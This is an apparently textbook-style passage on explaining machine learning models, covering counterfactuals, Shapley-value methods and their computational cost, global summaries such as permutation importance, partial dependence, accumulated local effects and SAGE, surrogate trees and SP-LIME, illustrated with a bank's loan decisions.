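A counterfactual explanation tells Nora about a different application that the bank would have approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find one by solving

minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original application, x′ is the altered one, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the applications. Nora scored 0.64 and needs more than 0.70, so y′ could be 0.71. The first term penalises applications that miss this target, and the second penalises those that differ a lot from hers. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to the target.

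The choice of distance determines which changes the search prefers. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much feature k typically varies between people. Suppose it is 10 percentage points for the debt ratio and 1 for the number of late payments. If lowering Nora's debt ratio from 55% to 30% would get her approved, that change has a distance of 2.5. If removing two late payments would also be enough, that has a distance of only 2, so the search prefers it.

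Measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged. A squared distance spreads the change over more features, because changing one feature by 2 units gives a distance of 4, while changing two features by 1 unit each gives only 2.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrated these effects on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for five students to get an average prediction. With a squared distance that ignored the features' different scales, the search changed one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. It also gave race, coded as 0 or 1, values such as −0.3, which they fixed by trying only 0 and 1 for race. With the recommended distance, the search changed only the exam score and, for the two black students, their race.

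This shows that the network's prediction for those two students depended on race. If the counterfactuals had not changed race, race could still have mattered, because a counterfactual shows only some of the changes that affect a decision.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong counterfactual, the closest input with a different decision, from a weak one, which is any input with a different decision. If Nora's strong counterfactual is at a distance of 2, the model must refuse every application closer to hers than that. A weak counterfactual at the same distance shows only that the bank would approve that particular application, and a much smaller change might also work.

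To confirm that a counterfactual is the nearest, the bank would have to rule out every closer application, and Barceló and colleagues' results suggest that this can be very hard for a neural network. Practical searches don't guarantee finding the nearest one. Wachter and colleagues run their search from several random starting points and keep the best result, because a search can get stuck at an application that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall.

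The nearest change isn't always the most useful, either. Nora can't remove late payments from her past, but she may be able to pay off debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals and taking into account which features they can change. Running the search from different starting points can produce these counterfactuals. But the search doesn't model how features affect each other, so a suggestion to earn more would ignore how a new job changes the rest of an application.

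### When the fitting happens

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a new surrogate for every question. If 1,000 applicants ask, the explainer draws 1,000 sets of altered inputs and runs 1,000 regressions, even if some applicants are almost identical. The search for an anchor also starts again for each question, but it tests rules instead of fitting a surrogate.

Wachter and colleagues search for a counterfactual by adjusting the input while keeping the neural network's weights fixed. They use the same optimisation algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, but a counterfactual search doesn't fit a model.

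FastSHAP does its fitting in advance. Jethani and colleagues train a neural network that takes an input and outputs all its attributions in a single pass. One might expect this to require a large set of correct Shapley values as training examples, which would be very expensive to compute. Instead, FastSHAP repeatedly picks a random input and a random set of features S, and adjusts the explainer to reduce

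[ v(S) − v(∅) − (sum of the attributions of the features in S) ]².

With KernelSHAP's weights, exact Shapley values give the lowest possible average error. Suppose the explainer outputs 0.37 for Omar's income and 0.15 for his debt. These add up to 0.52, but his score is 0.60 above the starting point, so FastSHAP adds half of the missing 0.08 to each, giving 0.41 and 0.19. The squared errors are (0.30 − 0.41)² = 0.0121 for income alone and (0.10 − 0.19)² = 0.0081 for debt alone, an average of 0.0101. The exact values, 0.40 and 0.20, give an average of 0.0100. Training moves the explainer towards the exact values, although the error can't reach zero because the two features interact.

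Jethani and colleagues measured how long FastSHAP and KernelSHAP took on two sets of photographs:

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 694 minutes | 146 minutes |
| Explaining 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 minutes | 0.04 minutes |
| Explaining 1,000 images with KernelSHAP | 454 minutes | 1,090 minutes |

At these speeds, FastSHAP saves enough time to make up for its training after about 1,500 explanations on CIFAR-10 and about 135 on Imagenette. On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, the original KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500.

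The bank can get a more accurate answer from a sampling method by running it for longer. FastSHAP's accuracy is fixed once training ends, and as with any trained network, the error may be larger for unusual applicants. By default, FastSHAP explains a second network, which Jethani and colleagues train to imitate the original model when some features are hidden. Errors in that imitation can end up in the attributions. If the bank retrains its credit model, it has to train both networks again.

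### What high dimensionality costs

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every set of known features, and d features have 2^d sets. Omar's two features have four sets, 20 features have 1,048,576, and the 23 predictors in the home-equity credit data have about 8.4 million. The marginal version averages the model's output over other applicants for every set. With 50 applicants, explaining one prediction from 20 features would take more than 52 million model runs.

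*ShapleyOG* (2026) calculates the total time as

total time = overhead + number of evaluations × time per evaluation.

An explainer adds computing time. If the model takes 0.01 seconds per evaluation, 2,048 evaluations take about 20 seconds. At 10 seconds each, they take almost six hours. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues found that LIME's running time also varied with the model. With 5,000 altered copies, LIME took under three seconds to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, but about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image classifier.

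The usual solution is to evaluate only a sample of the sets. Permutation sampling draws random orders of the features and averages what each feature adds to the prediction. KernelSHAP draws random sets and fits its weighted regression to them.

Both methods improve if every set is paired with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. They proved that Shapley values depend only on the differences between the outputs for complementary sets. In Omar's case, the difference between both features and neither is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and the difference between income alone and debt alone is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The attributions follow directly:

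income = (0.60 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.40

debt = (0.60 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.20

Evaluating complementary sets in pairs cancels out whatever they have in common, which removes it from the regression. Pairing also leaves fewer independent samples, so an improvement isn't guaranteed, although pairing helped on every dataset tested.

Their method, OddSHAP, first fits boosted trees to the sampled outputs to find which combinations of features matter. It then runs a regression that includes these combinations but leaves out everything that would cancel. They compared it with other methods using about 100 evaluations per feature. For four of their eight models, the table gives the other methods' mean squared error as a multiple of OddSHAP's:

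| Model | Features | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP (an improved KernelSHAP) | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 14 | 13 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Cancer | 30 | 26 | 8 | 71 |
| Health survey | 79 | 60 | 11 | 4 |
| Crime | 101 | 21 | 6 | 4 |

RegressionMSR also fits boosted trees to the samples and then corrects their errors. It was slightly better than OddSHAP on the smallest problem. The crime model has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible sets, and these methods estimated its attributions from 11,126 evaluations. OddSHAP's own computing time rises with the cube of the number of evaluations, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend limiting the number of combinations when there are many evaluations.

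The best method also depends on whether methods are compared by number of samples or by number of model evaluations. *Shapley Values* (2025) compared paired versions of KernelSHAP and permutation sampling on an example with ten features. Permutation sampling varied less for the same number of samples. But each of its paired samples reveals the ten features one by one, forwards and backwards, which takes many more evaluations than the two KernelSHAP needs for a pair of sets. KernelSHAP was therefore the better choice if evaluations were the main constraint.

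Sampling errors can be large enough to change an explanation. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compared estimates for text classifiers with nearly exact values and recorded the largest error for any word in each text. For KernelSHAP, this error was typically between 10% and 43% of the text's largest attribution, depending on the dataset. For a simpler sampling method, it was 16% to 84%. If the most important word has an attribution of 0.50, an error of 43% could give a word with no effect an attribution of about 0.2.

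A single set of estimates doesn't show how large their error is. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact values or guaranteed upper and lower bounds for neural networks that use tabular data. KernelSHAP was much faster in a single run, but repeating it 100 times to see how much its estimates varied took two to six minutes and still didn't reach the same accuracy. However, the method with guarantees is limited to fairly small problems, and it sometimes ran out of memory or exceeded the ten-minute limit.

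If an explainer has access to the model's structure, it may not need to sample. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and for models that sum the outputs of many trees.

Suppose a tree first tests whether income is above $40,000. For every set that includes income, TreeSHAP sends Omar down the branch that matches his income. For every other set, it sends him down both branches, weighted by how many training cases took each. All the sets that include income get the same result at this test, so the algorithm can process them together. It moves down the tree once, recording what share of the sets reaches each leaf, and keeps separate records for sets of different sizes because the Shapley formula weights them differently.

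For T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of D, the running time is proportional to T × L × D². Going through every set of M features would take time proportional to T × L × M × 2^M, according to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves, a depth of 6 and 20 features, the first formula gives about 2.3 million steps and the second about 1.3 trillion. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the time further, to T × L × D. Neither of the faster formulas depends on the number of features, so the bank could compute exact explanations for a boosted-tree model with hundreds of features.

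TreeSHAP's weighting by training cases approximates the conditional version of a missing feature. The algorithm also has an interventional version, which fills in the hidden features from a set of reference cases. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions give different attributions whenever features are correlated. Two banks with the same model and applicant could therefore report different values that are both exact, because "exact" means only that there is no sampling error.

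An explainer can also group several features and treat them as one. If the bank sorted the 23 credit features into five groups, such as payment history and current debt, there would be only 32 sets of groups to evaluate. For an image classifier, Fumagalli and colleagues divided each picture into 16 squares so they could evaluate all 65,536 sets and compare the sampling methods with exact values. Jethani and colleagues used a 14 × 14 grid, which reduced 50,176 pixels to 196 patches. That is still far too many for exact values, so they judged the explanations by removing the patches that each method ranked highest and measuring how often the classification changed.

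The explainer hides or reveals a whole group at once, so it can't show which feature within the group mattered. If a high income and a short employment history are in the same group, their effects could cancel out and leave the group with an attribution near zero. Groups work best when people already think of their members as one thing, like the columns of a one-hot encoding. Chugh and colleagues found that dividing an image into more patches doesn't always help. With more than 20 patches, explanations became less consistent for small pictures of handwritten digits but stayed stable for larger photographs.

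## How does an explainer summarise the behaviour of a whole model?

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an explanation summarises a model as a mean or median summarises millions of incomes. They call an explanation a "statistic of a function", meaning a rule that takes a complicated function, and possibly a distribution of data and a particular input, and returns a short list of numbers. Any such list keeps some facts about the model and discards the rest, just as the mean and median don't show how unequal the incomes are.

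Bordt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which question a statistic can answer. If an auditor wants to know whether the bank approves men and women at equal rates, comparing the two rates is better than inferring the answer from a general-purpose explanation.

A very small model can show how much the summaries differ. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or +1 with equal chance, independently of each other, and the target is

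y = x₁ × x₂.

A perfect model outputs +1 if the two features match and −1 if they don't.

### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts after someone shuffles one column of the data. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001. For N cases and a loss L, the importance of feature j is

(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

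In the example, a shuffled x₁ still has the right value in about half the cases. In the other half, the model outputs −1 instead of +1 or the reverse, a squared error of 4. Shuffling x₁ therefore raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1, so the model does worse with a shuffled x₁ than it would by ignoring both features.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) explains where the 2 comes from. With squared error, a perfect model and independent features, permutation importance is twice the average variance that remains when all the other features are fixed. If x₂ is fixed, the output still varies between −1 and +1, with a variance of 1.

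The importance score doesn't show whether the output rises or falls with x₁. Partial dependence is meant to show this. It sets the feature to the same value x in every row and averages the model's outputs:

PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to x).

If x₁ is +1 everywhere, the model outputs +1 for the half of the cases where x₂ is +1 and −1 for the other half, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 if x₁ is −1 everywhere, so the plot is a flat line at zero. Someone who saw only this plot would think the model ignores x₁.

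An individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate curve for each case, can reveal the problem. Half the curves would rise from −1 to +1 and half would fall from +1 to −1. Plotting partial dependence for both features together can also reveal it, but the 23 predictors in the home-equity data form 253 pairs, so the bank would have to choose which pairs to plot.

### Impossible cases

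Both methods change one feature and keep the rest of the row fixed. If features are correlated, the new rows can describe people who could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's outputs for them depend on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

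Hooker and Mentch tested how correlated features affect permutation importance, using simulated data with ten features and known coefficients. Five of the features had a coefficient of 1. When all ten features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking for linear models stayed correct because the true relationship was linear, so these models extrapolated it correctly.

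A linear model can also extrapolate badly, as Borgonovo and colleagues found with a regression that predicted Boston-area house prices, in thousands of dollars, and included interactions between pairs of features. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots gave an importance of about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. SHAP was also affected, attributing $448,000 to the property-tax rate for a house with a predicted price of $6,000. To compute this attribution, the explainer had run the model on combinations of features for which the predicted price was as low as minus $1 million. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, because its predictions are averages of training prices and so can't fall outside the range of those prices.

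Borgonovo and colleagues suggest shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features don't predict. They first convert each feature to a normal distribution by rank, and convert it back after shuffling so that no value falls outside the observed range. Their method lowered the importance of zoning from 220 to 0.72. Replacing the feature with an artificial copy called a knockoff, which also avoids unrestricted shuffling, lowered it only to 54.

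Restricted shuffling also measures something different from free shuffling. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, each of the two correlated features has a true importance of 0.167 under free shuffling with the correct formula, but only 0.033 under restricted shuffling, because most of the information in one feature is also in the other. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, discuss the number of rooms and the floor area of a house, which overlap in the same way. They argue that a discount for overlap makes sense for measuring what each feature adds, but not for identifying which features are useful predictors.

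Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing the feature and retraining the model. This avoids impossible cases, but it measures whether a new model needs the feature rather than how much the existing one relies on it.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, developed a curve that stays closer to the data than partial dependence does. To draw it for income, the explainer

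1. divides the range of incomes into intervals that contain equal numbers of applicants;
2. runs the model twice for each applicant, with income at the lower and the upper end of the applicant's own interval;
3. averages the differences between the two outputs within each interval;
4. adds up these averages, starting from the lowest interval.

If zₖ is the upper end of interval k and nₖ is the number of cases in it, the height of the curve at x is

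ALEⱼ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σ [ f(xᵢ with feature j at zₖ) − f(xᵢ with feature j at zₖ₋₁) ] − constant.

The outer sum runs up to the interval that contains x, the inner sum covers the cases in interval k, and the constant makes the curve average zero. No applicant's income changes by more than the width of one interval, so the altered applications remain fairly realistic.

Accumulated local effects avoid combining the effects of income and debt because each applicant's debt is the same in both runs of the model. Averaging the model's outputs for people who actually have a given income would combine the two effects if people with high incomes also have less debt.

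Apley compared the methods on a decision tree with 100 leaves, trained on 200 cases in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the target was x₁ + x₂². At low values of x₁, partial dependence was much too high because it included the tree's outputs for low x₁ and high x₂, where there were no data. The accumulated-effects curve was close to the truth. It also needs only two model runs per case. Partial dependence needs one run per case for every point on the curve, so a curve with 50 points takes 25 times as many runs.

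This method doesn't show the product x₁ × x₂ either. Moving x₁ from −1 to +1 raises the output by 2 in half the cases and lowers it by 2 in the rest, so the curve is flat. If the features are instead normally distributed with correlation ρ, the curve is ρ(x₁² − 1), while partial dependence is still zero. Apley doesn't think either answer is clearly better and warns against reading single-feature curves on their own when interactions are strong.

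### SAGE

SAGE divides a model's predictive power among its features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the predictive power of a set of features S as

v(S) = average loss with no features known − average loss with only S known.

The SAGE values are the Shapley values of v. They use the same formula as SHAP, but they divide up a reduction in error over the whole dataset instead of one output.

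In the example, the best guess without any features is 0, which has a mean squared error of 1. Knowing x₁ or x₂ alone doesn't improve the guess, but knowing both reduces the error to 0. The two features therefore share a predictive power of 1 and get 0.5 each.

Covert and colleagues point out that simpler methods fail because they consider too few sets of features. A method that tests each feature alone would give both x₁ and x₂ a score of zero. A method that removes one feature at a time and retrains would give two identical features zero each, since the retrained model can use the other one. SAGE gives each of them half of their joint credit.

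SAGE can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show this with two features that have a correlation of 0.6, where only the first affects the target. If the target equals the first feature and both features have a variance of 1, the second feature alone reduces the error by 0.36. It adds nothing once the first is known, so its SAGE value is 0.18, and the first feature gets 0.82.

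The conditional version of SAGE, like conditional SHAP, can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use. Covert and colleagues' algorithm approximates it with the marginal version, which gives an unused feature zero importance but runs the model on impossible combinations of feature values.

### Averaged SHAP values

Many analysts already have SHAP values for individual cases and average them to get a global ranking. For m cases, the importance of feature j is

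Iⱼ = (1/m) Σ |φᵢⱼ|,

where φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j in case i. The absolute values prevent positive and negative attributions from cancelling. In the product example, the SHAP value of x₁ is +0.5 whenever the output is +1 and −0.5 whenever it is −1. The plain average would be 0, while the average absolute value is 0.5.

For comparison, a model that adds the features instead, y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, has the same output variance as the product, but its features don't interact.

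| Summary of x₁ | y = x₁ × x₂ | y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Flat at 0 | Rises from −0.71 to 0.71 |
| Accumulated local effects | Flat at 0 | Rises from −0.71 to 0.71 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 2 | 1 |
| SAGE (squared error) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average absolute SHAP value | 0.5 | 0.71 |

SAGE gives the two models the same score. Their curves differ, but the product's curve is the same as that of a model that ignores x₁. An importance score and a curve together would at least show that x₁ matters in some way the curve misses.

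Another difference is that SAGE takes accuracy into account, while average SHAP values don't. Suppose the bank's model relies heavily on a feature that doesn't help it predict repayment. The feature would have a large average SHAP value because it changes the scores a lot, but its SAGE value on new data would be close to zero or negative.

Averaging absolute SHAP values hides whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output. *φ-Table* (2025) proposes using the average SHAP values only to decide which features to report, then fitting a simple surrogate to the model's outputs to estimate the direction and uncertainty of each feature's effect. Some important features still have no consistent direction. If a model outputs x₁ × x₂, for example, increasing x₁ raises the output when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative.

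Averaging also hides differences between groups. A feature that adds or subtracts 0.40 for 5% of applicants and does nothing for the rest has the same average as one that adds or subtracts 0.02 for everyone. *MELODY* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by grouping cases that have similar explanations and features that explain similar cases. For an animal classifier, such a summary might show that the model uses eyes to recognise many cats and ears to recognise many dogs.

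Their algorithm tries to group cases and features with as little loss of information as possible, but some loss is unavoidable. In one small example, it compresses a table of four cases and four features into two groups of cases and two groups of features. A table reconstructed from these groups gives one feature a weight of 0.067 in a case where it had none, because the feature mattered in a similar case.

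### When can a feature be dropped?

Analysts often discard features with small average SHAP values because they assume the model hardly uses them. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that this assumption can be wrong even when the average is exactly zero, using a counterexample in which all the data lie on a ring.

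The same thing can happen with only four equally common cases, where (x₁, x₂) is (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Suppose the model is

f = x₁ × (1 − 4x₂²).

In all four cases the output simply equals x₁. To explain the case (1, 0), the marginal version of SHAP needs the expected output when only x₁ is known. It draws x₂ from the data, where x₂ is 0 half the time and −1 or +1 otherwise. The model outputs 1 for the first half and −3 for the second, which averages to −1. The calculation is then:

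| Order | x₁ adds | x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| x₂ first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1 |

SHAP attributes the output entirely to x₂. The SHAP value of x₁ is zero in the other three cases too, so its average is zero. But x₁ is still needed, because when x₂ = 0 the output is 1 or −1 depending on x₁. The impossible cases, such as (1, 1), cancel out the effect of x₁ in the possible ones.

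Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by shuffling every column of the data independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values. The shuffled data include cases like (1, 1), where the SHAP value of x₁ is −2, so the average absolute SHAP value of x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5. The researchers prove that if a feature's average absolute SHAP value is exactly zero over all the combinations that shuffling can produce, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any of them, including the real cases.

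They also prove a result for averages that are small but not zero. Suppose the model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some function that doesn't use the feature has a mean squared difference from the model of less than

d² × ε.

KernelSHAP has a similar guarantee with an extra error term, whether or not its estimates are close to the true SHAP values.

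This guarantee is weak for models with many features. With 23 features, the limit is 529 × ε. A constant output of 0.5 is within 0.25 of any such model in mean squared difference, so the theorem is uninformative unless the average SHAP value is below about 0.0005. The limit also applies to the shuffled data, not specifically to real applicants. A large average SHAP value doesn't prove that the model needs the feature, because the feature might matter only in impossible cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say better methods exist for eliminating features, and offer theirs as a correction for people who already use SHAP this way.

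### Choosing features by importance

An analyst might instead want to keep the few features that predict best. A ranking can mislead here because, as *MinShap* (2026) emphasises, a feature's average contribution differs from what it adds once the others are known.

Suppose the target is x₁ + 0.6 × x₃, where x₁ and x₃ are independent and each has a variance of 1, and x₂ is a copy of x₁. The SAGE values are 0.5 for x₁, 0.5 for x₂ and 0.36 for x₃. An analyst who kept the two features with the highest values would keep x₁ and its copy and lose everything x₃ contributes, even though x₁ and x₃ together predict the target perfectly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites other counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, which show that the Shapley conditions don't guarantee a good selection of features.

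Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that an importance measure should give a feature a score of zero exactly when it adds no information about the target beyond what the other features provide. SAGE doesn't meet this requirement. They also warn that keeping the highest-ranked features doesn't control how often one selects an irrelevant feature by chance.

Rankings can still work well with enough data. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested SAGE and a related method, Shapley effects, which divides up the variance of the model's output. They drew 100 random resamples of each of four synthetic datasets whose relevant features they knew. They measured the amount of data as the number of cases in the smaller class divided by the number of features.

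| Model | Cases per feature | Did the top-ranked features match the relevant ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | Not consistently |
| Logistic regression | 18 | Much more often |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 100 | Almost never |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 200 | Mostly for SAGE and Shapley effects, rarely for average absolute SHAP values |

If the last figure applied to the bank's 23 features, the bank would need records of 4,600 defaulters. Real data could require more or fewer, since the study covered only two ways of generating data and didn't vary the correlation between features. Accuracy is also a poor check on whether the ranking selected the right features. All the XGBoost models had an AUC of 1.0 on test data, including those for which the ranking almost never found them.

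### Surrogate trees

A surrogate tree, which learns to imitate the model as TREPAN's trees did, can describe interactions that a ranking leaves out. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, expect the tree to reflect the model's statistical properties if the approximation is close enough. For classes, the usual measure of closeness is the share of cases on which the tree and the model agree. For numerical outputs, it is

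R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − mean of f)²,

where f is the model and g is the tree.

A tree that tests x₁ and then x₂ reproduces the product example exactly. But most tree-learning algorithms choose one test at a time, and here neither test helps on its own. After a test on x₁, half the cases in each branch are still +1 and half are −1. An algorithm that stops when a test brings no improvement would produce a tree with no tests, which matches the model's output half the time.

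Agreement figures like TREPAN's 86% to 96% need to be compared with a baseline. If the bank's model approves 90% of applicants, a tree that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time. High overall agreement can also hide frequent disagreement on a small group. If a tenth of applicants are self-employed, a tree could agree with the model on 95% of all applicants but on only half of the self-employed. The bank should measure agreement separately for the groups it cares about, and for refusals as well as approvals.

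### Selected cases

SP-LIME summarises a model by showing a few individual explanations, chosen to cover as many important features as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it together with LIME. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. The explainer runs LIME on every case in a dataset and records the absolute weight Wᵢⱼ of feature j in case i. For text, it then gives each feature the importance

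Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ ).

The coverage of a set of cases V is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ, for every j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V.

Finding the set of cases with the greatest coverage is computationally hard, so SP-LIME adds one case at a time, choosing the one that increases coverage most. This method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

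Suppose LIME explains four applicants by late payments and debt ratio, and a fifth by income and account age, with every weight equal to 1. Late payments and debt ratio each have an importance of √4 = 2, while income and account age each have an importance of 1. SP-LIME first picks one of the four similar applicants, which gives a coverage of 2 + 2 = 4. Picking another of the four would not increase the coverage, so it picks the fifth applicant next, which raises the coverage to 6.

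The reader sees two applicants but cannot tell that the first represents four people and the second only one. SP-LIME also ignores the sign of the weights. In the product example, the explanation for (1, 1) gives both features positive weights and so covers them both. Adding a case where their weights are negative would not increase coverage, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing one.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a simulation to compare SP-LIME with a random choice of cases. They trained pairs of random forests that were equally accurate on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data, because some artificial features were useful only in training and validation. A simulated user then tried to identify the better forest from explanations of the chosen cases. The user did better with SP-LIME's cases than with random ones, especially when shown only a few.

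In another experiment, people chose between two text classifiers that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One was 94.0% accurate on the standard test data but only 57.3% accurate on new web pages, because it relied on things like email headers. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the new pages. Each person saw explanations of six documents, and each explanation contained up to six words. People identified the classifier that worked better on new pages more often when SP-LIME had chosen the documents.

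## When is an answer on demand needed, and when a summary?

On-demand explanations are often local and summaries are often global, but scope and timing are separate matters, and all four combinations exist:

| | On demand | Summary prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | Nora telephones the bank to ask what would have got her approved | The model's documentation explains six past applications that SP-LIME selected |
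| Many cases together | An auditor asks how the model treats people with less than two years of credit history | The documentation has a chart of estimated repayment against debt ratio |

Arya and colleagues also treat these as two separate choices. In their guide to choosing an explainer, the user first chooses between a static explanation and an interactive one, which allows further questions, and only later between a local explanation and a global one. Their toolkit, like most research at the time, focused on static explanations.

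### What each costs and what each misses

Whoever writes a summary chooses which questions it answers. If the bank's statisticians plot repayment against debt ratio, the chart won't help someone who wants to know about short credit histories. An on-demand explainer lets the user choose the questions, which is better for people who know what they want to ask.

In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who used explainers such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Twenty-four of the 26 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 21 disliked how little they could find out about subgroups. They wanted on-demand answers about groups as well as single cases.

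A summary takes the same amount of computing however many people read it. To plot partial dependence for all 23 home-equity features, with 50 points per curve and 10,000 applicants, the bank has to run its model 11.5 million times. If an on-demand explainer needs 2,000 runs per question, the bank could answer 5,750 questions with the same number of runs. The bank has to compute the summary before anyone reads it, and again whenever it retrains the model. With on-demand answers, it runs the model only when people ask, but they have to wait, and the bank must keep old models for as long as someone might ask about decisions made with them. FastSHAP combines the two approaches, since the bank would train the explainer in advance and then answer each question almost at once.

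Statisticians can check a summary before they publish it, for example by measuring how often a surrogate tree agrees with the model on new cases. They can also test an on-demand explainer on sample questions, but nobody has checked the particular answer a user receives. Counterfactuals are an exception, because running the model once on the changed input can confirm them.

A claim about everyone similar to Nora is harder to check. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied an auditor who receives random cases, each with the model's decision and an explanation. Each explanation, like an anchor, consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. To test the rule, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. The number of cases required grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share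 of the population in the smallest region.

This is manageable if every anchor covers at least 1% of applicants. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also constructed a dataset with d features on which a linear explanation of certain cases either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 23 features, that is about one person in 31 billion. Real data may be easier. The theorem also assumes that the auditor can't choose the cases, whereas an auditor who could query the model freely could make up test cases inside the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model than a collection of decisions and explanations.

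Summaries and on-demand answers can both miss a rare rule. Suppose the model subtracts 0.40 from the scores of the 1% of applicants who live in one postcode. The postcode's average absolute SHAP value is only about 0.008, and a surrogate tree that leaves out the postcode could agree with the model on 99% of applicants.

On-demand answers reveal the rule only if someone asks about a person it affects. The chance that n random queries include at least one such person is

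1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which first exceeds 95% at n = 299. For a rule that affects 0.1% of applicants, it takes 2,995 queries. The auditor also has to notice the rule, and would see only about three unusual explanations among the 299.

An auditor who already suspects a particular feature may need far fewer queries. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) compares ways to find out whether a model uses a given feature. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If a fraction ε of these pairs get different decisions, the number of pairs needed to find one such pair with probability 1 − δ is proportional to (1/ε) × log(1/δ).

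For a linear model, one counterfactual is enough if the explainer measures distance in a straight line. The nearest counterfactual then changes every feature in proportion to its weight, so the auditor only has to check whether the suspected feature changed. This wouldn't work with the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, because the nearest counterfactual would usually change a single feature and the auditor would learn nothing about the others. Anchors may not reduce the number of queries at all in the worst case, although they did in Yadav and colleagues' experiments. All these results assume that the company answers truthfully.

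### Matching the explainer to the task

A rejected applicant needs an on-demand answer about her own application, and a counterfactual is the most direct one. A summary could mislead her, because paying off debt may raise scores on average but not raise hers. For a loan officer who has to confirm the model's recommendation, Arya and colleagues instead suggest showing similar past applicants who got the same decision.

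A developer tracing an error usually starts with one case and moves on to a group. If a borrower the model rated as safe defaults, and the attributions show that a long employment history raised the score, the developer will want to know whether the model makes the same mistake with other borrowers who have long employment histories. A summary the bank wrote before the default probably doesn't cover this, so the developer needs on-demand answers about both the borrower and the group.

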